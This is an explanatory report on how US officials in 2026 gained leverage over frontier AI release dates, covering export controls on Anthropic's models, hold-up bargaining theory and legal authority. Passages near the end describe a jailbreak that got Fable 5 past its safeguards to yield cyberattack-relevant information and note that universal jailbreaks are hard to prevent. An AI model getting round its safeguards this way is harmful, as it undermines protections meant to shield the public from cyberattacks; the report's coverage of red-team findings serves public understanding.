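# Government leverage over the release dates of frontier AI models, and whether officials can trade it for concessions

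## What a model release is and who decides its date

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time of its release. In the United States, the company that trains such a model has usually decided when other people may use it. In 2026 federal officials began to share in that decision. They put two models from the developer Anthropic under export control, asked its rival OpenAI to limit the launch of another, and drew up a nominally voluntary procedure for government review of new models.

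A launch date is worth money to a developer, so an official who can move it has leverage, meaning the ability to change the other side's decision by imposing a large enough loss if it refuses. A concession is anything a developer gives, or gives up, to end or avoid that pressure. It might address the danger that officials cite, as a stronger filter against hacking requests would, or it might concern something unrelated, such as the terms of a military contract.

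### The stages of a release

Releasing a model means making it available to users outside the developer. Before release, employees test the model and use it to write software and help train its successors. Developers can limit this internal use too. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a model whose full internal deployment the company delayed while it strengthened its monitoring. Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says many of the most worrying risks arise during internal use. In remarks on the site of the advocacy group Encode, she adds that barriers to release would give companies more time with advanced models that independent experts cannot examine. If a government delays a release without also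 limiting internal use, the company can keep running the model internally.

A staged release starts with a few approved users and widens later. Developers often choose partners as the first outside users. Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at breaking into software, with 50 organisations that used it to find and patch flaws in their own systems, according to DeepLearning.AI's *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government tested the model under a project called Glasswing.

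The next stage is general access, in which customers reach the model over the internet, through a chat application or a programming interface that lets their own software send it requests. The model stays on computers that the developer owns or rents. Anthropic took this step in June 2026 with Fable 5, a revised version of Mythos for the public. Some developers go further and publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who downloads them can run a copy and, with some skill, retrain it to remove its safeguards. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 and published the weights separately, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

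While a model runs on computers its developer controls, the developer can undo most of a release by closing accounts, blocking a country or switching the model off. It cannot take back what users have already learned from the model, or the thousands of answers a rival may have saved to train its own. Published weights cannot be recalled at all, because nobody has a list of who holds copies, and the copies run without any contact with the developer. Officials can therefore restrict a hosted model before its launch or months afterwards, but an order against downloadable weights has to come before publication to have much effect.

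### Why the date matters to the company

Competing launches come close together. Between the start of June and July 8, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6. Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 after 59 days. At that pace, a 30-day delay would use up about half of a model's time as its developer's newest product. The review procedure of June 2026 allows up to 30 days of early government access, although part of that period could overlap with the company's own tests. The developer has already paid to train a model by the time it is ready for release, so waiting postpones income and saves little money.

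Customers can leave while a release is delayed. A business that reaches a model through a programming interface can often switch to a competitor with modest changes to its software, though it must then test everything again, and a long contract may keep it from switching. The prospect of review affects plans even when no official has objected. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the 30 days. TechTarget, a publisher for corporate technology buyers, told chief information officers to plan for slower releases.

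Share offerings make release dates matter even more, because investors in a young AI company are paying mostly for revenue it has yet to earn. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported in September that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so a one per cent change in that valuation would be about $14 billion.

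It is harder to show that any particular government action has changed the timing of an IPO. When Semafor covered the GPT-5.6 request in June, it added that OpenAI was considering delaying its IPO, "perhaps coincidentally". Citing *The New York Times*, it attributed the possible delay to a choppy stock market and the volatile debut of SpaceX shares. By September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving a different reason, saying the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions".

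### Three causes of delay

Some delays are the company's own decision. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei disclosed on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.

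A company that ignores a legal order, such as the June 2026 export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, breaks the law. Officials can also press a company without issuing an order, which is known as jawboning. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 followed a government request of this kind.

Voluntary delays, delays under pressure and ordered delays can look the same from outside. A company under pressure may prefer to present a delay as its own caution, and officials may describe a demand as cooperation. The difference lies in what would have happened if the company had launched anyway. The delay was voluntary if there would have been no consequences, and ordered if the company would have faced a penalty under an existing legal requirement. It was the result of pressure if the launch would have been lawful but the company had reason to expect that officials would punish it in some other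 way.

A limit on a model's release can also begin as the company's choice and later become, at least in part, one that officials want to keep. Anthropic chose, out of caution, to limit Mythos Preview to partners. Around the end of April 2026, the White House opposed its plan to add another 70 organisations, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both those users and the government. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, an Anthropic spokesperson responded that "compute is not a constraint" and called the talks collaborative.

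### The federal bodies involved

The Department of Commerce houses two of the units that matter most. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology reach foreign persons, and its decisions bind companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models that developers agree to give it access to. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes Trump's September 2026 order that agencies write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", after which the unit became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its web page (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation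 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*) lists voluntary agreements, evaluations and guidelines among its tasks, but no power to clear or refuse a release.

The Commerce Secretary oversees both the unit that asks for access and the bureau that can restrict a model by law. This does not prove that Commerce uses one to strengthen the other, but a developer deciding whether to decline a voluntary test would have reason to consider the possibility.

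Two offices close to the President set policy but do not issue licences. The Office of the National Cyber Director advises on cybersecurity and coordinates the agencies that work on it, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy does similar work for science and technology. Companies take requests from these offices seriously because they assume the President supports them.

The Pentagon has a different kind of power because it is a very large customer. Early in 2026, in a dispute over the military use of Anthropic's models, the government declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Other agencies have narrower roles. Trump's June order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and to design the voluntary review, according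 to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

### No general power of approval

As of early December 2026, no US statute gives an agency general power to approve a model before release. In May, while the White House was weighing a review system, Ball and Frazier (2026) wrote in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration lacked authority to make vetting mandatory. LawAI's earlier legal analysis, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, concluded that comprehensive federal oversight, including licences to distribute frontier systems, would probably need substantial new legislation.

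Under section 3(c) of Trump's June order, nothing in the review provision authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands-on AI oversight* (2026). Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the AI safety accord Trump and six companies signed on September 29 also created no new regulatory requirements.

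Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) lists among the year's bills the American AI Security Act, a proposal for mandatory review that other members of Congress introduced on September 18. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), the obstacles that month were a lack of consensus in Congress and Trump's opposition to regulation.

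The position had not changed by the end of the year. On November 30, Amodei was still suggesting that new legislation could empower CAISSI to decide when a pause in training was warranted. A week later, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) treated a federal standard as something the November elections might bring, with Democrats due to take control of both chambers in January.

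The word "general" matters because narrower laws, above all export law, do apply to models in particular circumstances. Developers can also end up waiting for government clearance that no law requires. This is called de facto licensing, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) applies the term to the federal review arrangements of 2026.

### From voluntary commitments to intervention

Federal involvement began in July 2023, when seven companies gave the Biden White House voluntary commitments that included security testing before release. That October, Biden signed an executive order that required developers to notify the government when they trained a model above a certain size. The order imposed testing and reporting duties but left the release decision to the company. Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while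 prioritizing security*, and promised lighter regulation. The testing unit kept evaluating models after the revocation, including those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

The government's approach changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems and applications on its own. Within about a month, the Commerce Department had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House also prepared an executive order on early access to new models, but Trump called off the signing in May, reportedly after several technology executives objected (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026).

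The order that Trump signed on June 2 was narrower than the May draft. It allowed the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, down from 90, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some industry officials had wanted 14. The companies evidently had some leverage while the rules were still in draft. A developer with a finished model and an announced launch date has less, and the disputes that followed that summer were about particular models.

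### Chronology of 2026

- March: The White House rejects Anthropic's limits on military use of its Claude models and bars them from such use.
- April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and shares it with selected organisations.
- Around the end of April: The White House opposes wider access to Mythos Preview.
- May 5: Commerce announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
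- May: Trump calls off the signing of an executive order on frontier models.
- June 2: Trump signs a narrower order, with voluntary early access for the government.
- June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public.
- June: Commerce requires export licences for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.
- June: The White House asks OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to users whom the government approves.
- July 8: Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, as the Center for American Progress recounts.
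- September 18: Members of Congress introduce the American AI Security Act.
- September 28: Reuters reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.
- September 29: Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- October 13: Conner writes that the administration has still not published its review framework.
- November 3: Democrats win both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections.
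- November 30: Amodei discloses Anthropic's pause on general releases of new frontier models.

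## Why control over the release date gives officials bargaining power

Holding back a finished model gives officials leverage only if the developer would lose more by refusing their demand than by accepting it. The threatened loss depends on how much the developer loses with each day of delay and how long a court would need to end the hold, so even an unlawful hold can provide leverage if it lasts for a while. Leverage also depends on how likely the company thinks officials are to carry out the threat. Officials have their own reason to settle if government agencies want to use the model or if the hold makes foreign customers nervous.

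### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has a model ready to launch, and each day of delay costs it $20 million. Officials threaten to hold the release unless the company gives them something they want. If the company refuses and sues, there is a probability of 0.6 that a judge will issue an injunction, a court order that ends the hold, on day 14. Otherwise the hold lasts 90 days. The expected hold is therefore

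0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 90 = 44.4 days

and the expected cost to the company, F, is 44.4 × $20 million = $888 million. That is the most the company would concede.

The hold costs the government the equivalent of $5 million a day, perhaps because its own agencies are waiting for the model. Over 44.4 days this comes to G = $222 million. A deal that releases the model at once saves the government that amount and saves the company F = $888 million, for a total gain of $1,110 million. To split the gain equally, the company concedes something worth (F − G)/2 = $333 million. This leaves the company $555 million ahead after subtracting the concession from its savings, and the government $555 million ahead after adding the concession to its own.

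If the government needs the model as badly as the firm needs the sale, a day of delay costs each of them $20 million, and the concession falls to zero. The table shows this case and others, in millions of dollars.

| What changes | Expected hold (days) | F | G | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 888 | 222 | 333 |
| The injunction on day 14 is certain | 14 | 280 | 70 | 105 |
| Delay costs the government $20 million a day | 44.4 | 888 | 888 | 0 |
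| Delay benefits the government by $5 million a day | 44.4 | 888 | −222 | 555 |
| Officials hold rivals' models too, so delay costs the developer only $8 million a day | 44.4 | 355 | 222 | 67 |
| Both sides put the chance that officials carry out the threat at one in four | 11.1 | 222 | 56 | 83 |

The equal split is only a convention, and which side gets most of the gain depends on tactics. The company would be better off making any concession below $888 million than accepting the hold. Officials would gain from settling even if they paid the company, as long as the payment was under $222 million.

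The example also assumes that every day of delay costs the same, but the first few days may cost little and the day a rival launches may cost a great deal. It assumes that the company cares only about the average outcome, but a company in the middle of selling shares might pay more than $888 million to avoid a 40 per cent chance of a 90-day hold. And it assumes that both sides know all the figures. If they do not, officials may ask for too much and end up enforcing a hold that neither side wanted.

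The example assumes that the concession is worth as much to officials as the company loses by making it, which is often false. A friendly public statement may be worth a lot to a politician and do the company little harm, so the two sides can easily agree on it. The example also assumes that officials will keep to the deal. A company that expects a new demand next month will give up less to satisfy this one.

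If a model is dangerous, officials may also think that each day without it benefits the public. They then have a stronger bargaining position because they lose nothing by waiting, and the concession rises to $555 million. The calculation is the same whether or not the concession is related to the danger.

### Winning too late

In the example, a company that is certain to win its injunction on day 14 still concedes $105 million, because the injunction ends the hold but does not recover the two weeks of lost sales or the customers who signed with a competitor in the meantime.

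This situation closely resembles what economists call the hold-up problem, in which one party makes an investment that it cannot easily move elsewhere and the other then demands better terms. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printer who installs a press for a publisher at $5,500 a day, which is just enough to break even. Once the press is in place, the printer's best alternative is a second publisher who would pay $3,500, so the first can push the price down to almost that level and keep nearly $2,000 a day.

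The printer can also threaten to withdraw the press from a newspaper publisher that has no other press available. Klein and colleagues observed that this threat is credible even when it is illegal and a court could forbid it, because even a very short interruption costs a newspaper so much. They suggested this as one reason newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers, who can more easily tolerate a delay, generally do not.

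The developer of a frontier model faces both the printer's problem and the newspaper's, because it has already spent the training money and its product goes out of date quickly. In a footnote, Klein and colleagues applied their point to private investment in politically unstable countries, where the government may be the party that takes advantage. They expected firms that fear a hold-up to invest less in assets that would expose them to one, and to pay for standby facilities they would not otherwise need. The spare weeks that lawyers told AI developers to consider adding to their 2026 launch schedules are a similar burden.

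Even a farsighted printer may not have a contract that prevents all this. *That Great Klein (1996) Paper* (Peter Klein, 2009) summarises Benjamin Klein's 1996 argument that parties deliberately leave gaps in their contracts because closing another gap would cost more than it was worth. An AI developer usually has no contract guaranteeing its launch date at all.

Hold-ups are harder to identify in practice than to define in theory. *The holdup game* (2020) draws this contrast and discusses the standard example, in which the car-body maker Fisher Body is supposed to have held up General Motors. AI releases present the same difficulty. If a company accepts a condition after two weeks of delay, it may have given in to pressure, or officials may have persuaded it.

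In *Governance by Shakedown* (2026), the political scientist Mark Pollack gives recent American examples of targets that settled even though courts sided with those that fought. In early 2025, executive orders suspended the security clearances of five elite law firms and directed agencies to review their clients' federal contracts. Four firms sued, won temporary relief within days and later obtained permanent injunctions, which were still under appeal in September 2026. The fifth, Paul Weiss, settled within a week and pledged $40 million of free legal work. Eight other firms then settled before any order named them. The administration collected promises of nearly $1 billion in legal services.

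Pollack attributes such settlements to the gap between "fast pain" and "slow guardrails". But the guardrails were fairly fast in the law firms' case. The settling firms probably feared losses that no judge could prevent, such as clients leaving to protect their own government business. Paul Weiss's chairman called the order an "existential risk". Pollack's examples are also famous, so they are unlikely to include a threat that somebody quietly ignored.

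Winning in court may not restore a company's relationship with the government either. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction against the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label, but in September it was still not on the list of AI companies approved for the department's classified networks. Concessions can also outlast the legal basis for the threat that produced them. According to Pollack, the administration concluded eighteen trade deals under the threat of tariffs before the Supreme Court struck the tariffs down. The other countries have so far kept to those deals, partly because they face new tariffs under other laws.

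### Making the threat believable

Once the company in the example has refused, carrying out the hold costs the government $5 million a day and brings it nothing, so the company may doubt that officials would do it. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), studied threats like this, which the threatener would rather not carry out. They work if the threatener can bind itself in advance in a way the other side can see. In his example, a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house makes an enforceable bet to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

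In the invented example, officials would get $880 million if they could bind themselves to demanding it, and the company would get its model released without conceding anything if it could bind itself to that position. Both sides most commonly bind themselves through reputation. A public order commits officials more than a private telephone request does, because withdrawing the order looks like a retreat, whereas they can let the request lapse.

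The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how far a public position can be from a private one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* cited a source familiar with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's thinking, who said Hegseth's bottom line was "all lawful uses" of Anthropic's models. But on March 4, five days after Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote that the two sides were "very close" in an email that Anthropic included in a court filing. The next day, Michael announced on social media that there was no active negotiation.

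The main danger of this tactic is that both sides may use it. Schelling warned that two parties can bind themselves to incompatible positions and end in stalemate, which is roughly what happened here. Anthropic had publicly refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the dispute went to court. The theory may also overstate how calculating negotiators are. Almost everyone else involved told Axios that the two sides would have agreed without Hegseth and Amodei. Schelling conceded that an observer can seldom tell a deliberate tactic from instinct or accident.

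Bargaining power also depends on which topics are open for discussion, because a negotiator can use an unrelated threat only by linking it to the matter at hand. In Schelling's example, two sides are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, and one threatens to raise a different tariff. The other side's negotiators are partly protected if they have no authority to discuss other tariffs. By the same logic, a developer is safer in a review limited to hacking risks than in open-ended talks with the White House.

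Adding issues to a negotiation can also make a settlement easier, because each side can compromise without visibly abandoning its position. Axios raised the possibility that Anthropic would agree to parameters on lawful use and also donate to Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that the President promotes. The donation would have been a concession unrelated to any risk from the models.

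### What officials want from a threat

The economist Fred McChesney argued in *Rent extraction and rent creation in the economic theory of regulation* (1987) and a later book that politicians can gain by threatening to impose a cost and then accepting payment for holding back. Earlier economists had explained regulation mainly as a favour that government sells to producers, for example by protecting them from competition. McChesney meant to supplement that theory, according to a review from the Independent Institute. Sidak's *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power* summarises McChesney's central assumption, which is that officials are self-interested and take a portion of the wealth that they refrain from expropriating altogether.

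If McChesney is right, someone who looks only for new rules will miss much of what officials do with their power, because a successful threat leaves the law unchanged. The company makes a donation or drops a lawsuit, and the model comes out on time.

The assumption of self-interest is also the theory's weak point. *A New Economic Theory of Regulation*, another review of the book, describes the older belief that governments step in when markets fail, for instance because a firm can impose significant costs on others. A model that helps people break into computers fits that description well. An official who drops an objection after the developer has fixed a dangerous flaw looks much like McChesney's politician from the outside. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the concession reduced the danger.

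Regulatory agencies can bargain in the same way, a practice the law professor Lars Noah called "administrative arm-twisting" in a 1997 article. His *Governance by the Backdoor* describes how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses its licensing and enforcement powers to secure "voluntary" compliance with demands it has never put into a binding rule. Noah objects that, even when the agency could have imposed the same demand by regulation, the informal route skips the safeguards required for regulations, such as public comment and judicial review.

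Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) supports Noah's account of the pressure but mostly not of the motive. It drew on interviews with 135 people in government, industry and advocacy groups. Companies that need an agency's approval follow its non-binding advice more closely when the approval is valuable, when they are unsure of getting it, when reapplying would be expensive and when the agency is free to delay. A former senior FDA official advised applicants to find out what the agency wants, then "do it and don't argue". Staff at the consumer group Public Citizen, which often criticises the FDA as too lenient, agreed that the agency has high leverage before approval. But Parrillo attributed most of the pressure to how Congress designed the approval schemes, and found that bad faith among officials was not the normal cause.

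That defence does not fully apply to AI. Congress has not designed an approval scheme for frontier models, so pressure over a release date reflects officials' own choices more. Officials also start with less leverage than the FDA, because a drug company cannot sell a new drug without the FDA's approval.

Some scholars think informal threats can be better than rules. The law professor Tim Wu argued in 2011 that in a fast-changing industry, a binding rule is based on poor information and then lasts for years, while doing nothing leaves the public with no say at an important moment. He argued that a threat is faster than a rule and easier to abandon. *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (Brito 2014) summarizes and attacks Wu's argument.

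Brito answers that agencies have other choices, including inquiries, workshops and emergency rules. He also doubts that officials can be trusted with power that no procedure constrains. After the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission announced four "Internet Freedoms" in a 2004 speech, the commission investigated a small telephone company for allegedly blocking internet calls. The company made a "voluntary" payment of $15,000 to end the case. Courts later found that the commission lacked authority to make such rules. Wu's concern about speed is still serious for AI, since a model may be out of date before an ordinary inquiry ends. An emergency rule would address that concern only if a statute gave the agency power over the release.

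### What weakens the officials' position

The government often wants the model too. Axios reported that some federal officials believed Anthropic was a big reason the United States was six to twelve months ahead of China in using AI for national defence. Insiders also told Axios that competitors might need months to match Anthropic's models in warfare. These sources are unnamed, and some had an interest in a settlement, but agencies behaved as if they agreed. Tech Brew's *Washington just can't quit Anthropic* reported that the National Security Agency apparently had access to Mythos Preview while the Pentagon was still fighting the company.

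Such divisions among agencies make a threat less believable. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that agencies create exceptions for themselves when they dislike the result of another agency's failed negotiation.

Anthropic kept growing despite the blacklisting. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion, according to Tech Brew. But a ban on government use still allows private sales, so this growth is weak evidence of how the company would cope with a long hold on its newest model.

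Foreign competition limits what a hold can achieve. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* said in July 2026 that Chinese models reportedly did most of what Fable 5 could do, and that US export controls cannot restrict them. Customers who lose access to an American model can switch to Chinese ones. A hold also does less for security if the dangerous ability is widely available. Anthropic's tests found that the hacking technique behind the June order was not unique to Fable 5, though the company had an obvious interest in that result.

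Using the power can also make foreign buyers wary of American suppliers. After the June order, *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reported concern among European and Canadian leaders that US rules could cut off projects without warning. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) described a rush towards "sovereign AI", systems that a country controls itself. According to *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026), the French presidential candidate Gabriel Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

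The European Union was already moving in this direction. In June it unveiled a package of proposals to ensure that no supplier has a "kill switch" for sensitive public computing, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. Laws of that size take months to draft, so the order probably did not prompt the package, but it gave supporters a vivid example.

These costs arrive slowly and fall largely on American companies and later governments, so an official deciding whether to continue a hold this week may give them little weight. In the short run, the hold can also give Washington something to trade with other countries. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that the EU had to seek access to the models from the White House because Anthropic could not restore it alone.

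### What strengthens it

A hold does the most damage when it applies to one company and its rivals can still take its customers. If officials held every comparable model, customers would have fewer alternatives, so the concession in the table falls from $333 million to $67 million. Officials can also treat companies differently without making a second threat. During the Pentagon dispute, the government signed new deals with other frontier AI companies, which reduced its dependence on Anthropic and showed what companies could gain by cooperating.

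Developers also expect to deal with the same officials on their next model. A company that wins this month's argument might face a slower or less friendly review two months later. Parrillo found that regulated firms hesitate to go over the heads of frontline officials for fear of damaging the relationship, and that even a baseless fear can have this effect. Officials can also accept the drawbacks of one hold because carrying it out makes their next threat more believable, including to companies that only watched. The eight law firms that settled before any order had named them were reacting to what had happened to other firms.

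Several agencies acting at once can increase the pressure. One might restrict exports while another cancels contracts and a third opens an investigation. The company then has to defeat or satisfy each of them, and a deal with one may not bind the rest. This works best when the White House coordinates the agencies, which may otherwise undercut one another, as they did over Anthropic.

### What developers can do about it

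A developer's most direct counter-leverage is the government's need for its models. The developer can slow cooperation that no law requires, such as early access for testing, or refuse to build a special version. Klein and colleagues noted that the prospect of losing future business leads parties to honour many contracts without a court forcing them to. Likewise, if officials use a voluntary test to extract favours, companies may share less next time. But a developer that withholds a defensive tool during a security emergency may lose public sympathy and persuade officials that they need compulsory powers.

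Outside support for a company makes a hold more politically damaging for officials. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts had demanded the order's reversal by the time Anthropic met Commerce officials on June 15, three days after the order. Publicity is especially useful against a demand that officials would be embarrassed to defend. But officials find it harder to back down once they have taken a public position, so a company may prefer to keep a dispute quiet while a private settlement still looks possible.

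A company can also make its refusal more believable by publishing a rule in advance against certain uses of its models, because a later concession would then be embarrassing. Rivals could agree to reject the same unrelated demand, although each would be tempted to accept it and launch first, and competition law might limit what they could agree to.

Schelling thought the best defence was to carry out the act before anybody could make the threat. An AI developer would do this by releasing early. An early launch gives a hosted model little protection. The June order, for example, reached Fable 5 only days after its public release. Publishing the weights would work better, but the company could no longer charge for every copy.

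## Orders: export controls and the other legal powers over a release

On June 12, 2026, the US government for the first time used a legal order to stop the release of a frontier model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. Within five hours, Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone. Lawyers disagree about whether export-control law gives the Commerce Department the power to require such a licence.

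### The launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic said in its launch post that Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers to detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. When a classifier flagged a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. On average, this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Mythos 5 did not have the hacking safeguards and went only to the partners who already had Mythos Preview.

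Anthropic conceded in its launch post that it was probably impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks, which get round a model's safeguards and unlock a wide range of blocked abilities. Outsiders paid to find flaws through a bug bounty had found no universal jailbreaks in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial.

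Anthropic told officials about the June 9 launch date several times and they did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In Freifeld's report for Reuters, a person close to the company said that the government had also helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its deployment. No law required such approval, and it would not have bound officials who later changed their minds.

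Officials were already uneasy about who had Mythos Preview. They had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm with suspected ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Other news accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

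The White House told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the shutdown, after learning that a foreign entity tied to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that concern about Chinese access was also a motive for the eventual order. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that Semafor's report rested on a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue. But if the White House and the *Post* are right, officials already had export controls in mind when they received the warning about Fable 5.

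### From a telephone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 in its first days and documented a way to get past its safeguards and obtain information that could help in a cyberattack. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and he did so that day. Herrera and Nolan attribute this account to two sources familiar with Amazon, and also report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

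Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon has said publicly only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. That deadline would have expired at 2:30 p.m., but the legal order did not arrive until 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). For most of the afternoon, the company was under heavy pressure but had no legal duty to comply.

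Lutnick's letter changed that by requiring Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to a foreign national anywhere. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

### Why a ban on foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick's order allowed American citizens and lawful permanent residents to keep using the models, but Anthropic could not tell which users they were. People open an account with little more than an email address, and a commercial virtual private network can disguise where they are, as the R Street Institute noted in its critique of the order. Knowing users' locations would not have been enough, because the ban also covered people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents.

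Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software. An American business might build Fable 5 into a sales tool and let its staff in several countries use it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned customers that such indirect use could count as a deemed export, which is a release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country that the law treats as an export to that person's home country. It told them to find out which of their foreign employees could reach the models. Mythos 5 had far fewer users, but they were large organisations that presumably employed many foreigners, as Anthropic itself did.

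Anthropic could not have complied that evening without shutting everyone out, and R Street called compliance "completely impossible". Given several months, though, Anthropic could have demanded proof of citizenship or residence, much as banks check their customers' identities, but many users would have refused to provide it. It is unclear whether Lutnick expected a worldwide shutdown, but officials had asked for the removal of both models at 1 p.m., and the licence requirement led to their removal.

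### The two accounts

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI and crypto czar, gave the government's version on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak in Fable 5, and that Amodei refused when the administration asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Fortune (2026) reported that he said the administration then issued the export control reluctantly and hoped Fable 5 could return to general release as soon as possible. Tom's Hardware quoted him as saying "the ball is in Anthropic's court".

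*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

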